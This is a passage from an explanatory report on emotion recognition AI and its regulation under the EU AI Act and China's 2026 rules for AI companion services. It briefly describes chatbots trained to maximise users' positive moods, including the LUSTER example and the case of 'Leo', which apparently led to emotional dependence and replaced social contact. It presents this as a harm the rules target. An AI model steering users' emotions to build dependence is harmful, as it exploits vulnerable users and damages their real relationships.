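A fair comparison would randomly assign classes to use the same version of Moodle with or without emotion detection. A third group could receive random emotion labels, to show whether teachers benefit from correct labels or only from being prompted to check on a student. The researchers would need many classes, because one good teacher can raise participation across a whole class.

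### What the EU bans, and why

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Using federated learning would not exempt a school, because the ban applies to inferring emotions, regardless of where the data is kept.

Recital 44 of the Act gives two reasons. The first is serious concern about the scientific basis of these systems, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. The recital lists shortcomings in reliability, specificity and generalizability, three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues set for inferring an emotion from a face. The second reason is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students, which could lead to unfair treatment.

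The European Commission wrote in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that the exceptions do not cover general monitoring of stress or wellbeing, so a system to detect burnout among staff remains illegal. A camera that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep is legal without an exception, because the Act doesn't count fatigue or pain as an emotion.

For uses outside work and education, the Act relies on its definition of an emotion recognition system. The European Commission (2026) explains in guidelines published in July that such a system uses biometric data, such as information from the face and voice, to identify or infer what people feel or intend. The Commission reads the workplace ban as limited to biometric data too, although Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention such data. An employer who estimates morale from the wording of staff emails, as one Microsoft patent application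 proposes, would therefore fall outside the ban.

### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The amendment kept the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education but postponed the duties for permitted uses, all of which the Act classes as high-risk.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
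|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is operating | 2 August 2026 | None |
| High-risk duties for permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |

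Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the date of the first ban. The University of Michigan's *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* instead gives 1 August 2024, the date the Act as a whole entered into force. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duty to inform people kept its original date, and The National Law Review gives the new date for the high-risk duties.

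Those duties will include requirements on training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. They could improve products considerably, but if vendors may measure accuracy against annotators' labels, meeting the requirements will show little about whether the products detect what people feel.

### Feeds and text chatbots under EU law

A company can legally infer people's emotions from their faces while they watch its video feed at home. Since August 2026, it has had to inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first use. The Commission's example is a pop-up before a computer game, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions.

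A company doesn't have to explain in the notice why it reads emotions. It could meet this duty by announcing that it reads them, without mentioning that it chooses videos to produce more smiles. The Commission notes that data protection law may also require the company to disclose its purposes.

It is less clear whether BlitzMe counts as emotion recognition. Recital 18 excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions such as a smile, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. BlitzMe records each smile as a like and uses it to predict what the viewer will enjoy, which a regulator could reasonably call an inference about amusement. The developer could argue that the app only detects smiles. The Commission leaves explaining the definition in detail to separate guidelines on high-risk systems, which were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

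A chatbot that infers mood only from the words a user types falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, as does a feed that infers it from clicks. If the same chatbot also infers mood from tone of voice, its operator has to inform the user. Because the definition depends on the type of data and not on how the company uses the estimate, a developer could train a text companion to make its users' next emotion as positive as possible, as researchers did with LUSTER, without falling under the emotion recognition rules. The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques could still apply, but only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

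### China's rules on companion services

Chinese regulators expect companion services to notice when users are in trouble. Article 11 of the December 2025 draft rules, which went furthest, required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation.

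The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, dropped both the general duty to assess emotions and the human takeover. Article 13 instead requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy. What they must do next depends on what they find:

- If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
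- If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must remind them, for example with a pop-up, that they are talking to an AI.

China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), summarized the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. That is roughly right in practice, because a provider can't respond to distress it hasn't noticed, and the required safety assessments cover how providers identify users in extreme states. But the rules don't specify a method or a level of accuracy, so a provider could rely entirely on what users write, without camera or voice analysis.

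Reserving outside contact for the gravest cases makes sense when detection is unreliable. An unnecessary call could do serious damage if the guardian is the reason the user is upset. The word "clearly" gives some protection against such calls.

The final rules also bar companion providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence. A developer who rewards only good moods could have neither goal and still produce both results, as happened to Leo in the earlier example. Article 8 covers some of these cases by prohibiting excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence and damages their real relationships.

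The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft of China's rules might cover only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version applies to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says that work assistants and educational services are excluded if they don't offer it. The Moodle system would therefore probably be exempt in China, though still banned in the EU. China's rules would also cover a text companion that falls outside the EU's definition. Fines are low, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when users come to harm, but regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

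### Whether weak validity justifies a ban

EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, a submission from an American privacy group, defends the ban partly on the ground that no scientific evidence shows that the software works. If that is right, workers lose privacy to software that gives employers no reliable information. Its mistakes are also hard to contest, since a saleswoman would have more trouble proving that she was interested in a meeting than proving that her sales figures are wrong.

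Poor validity alone is a weak basis for this ban, however. The Act allows medical uses, yet if software can't read a worker's emotions for a manager, there is little reason to expect it to do better for a doctor. Managers and interviewers also misread faces, and they are still allowed to judge emotions this way. An auditor can at least check a program for bias by running the same thousand pictures through it. But a biased program repeats its error at every company that buys it, so it can affect far more people than a biased manager of one team.

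A ban that rested only on poor accuracy would also lose its justification if the software improved. Many workers would like accurate software even less, because it would show managers who is bored, frightened or thinking of leaving. The imbalance of power is the stronger reason for the ban, since it applies however well the software works. It also explains the medical exception better, because a patient usually has something to gain from an accurate reading.

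Regulators could instead allow any product whose vendor proves that it works. But the proof would depend on workers reporting honestly how they feel, and few would do that if their employer could see the answers. Independent researchers could keep the answers and the face scores confidential, but workers would then have little reason to put on expressions for the camera. The software might pass that test and still fail at work, where workers would have that reason if managers could see the scores.
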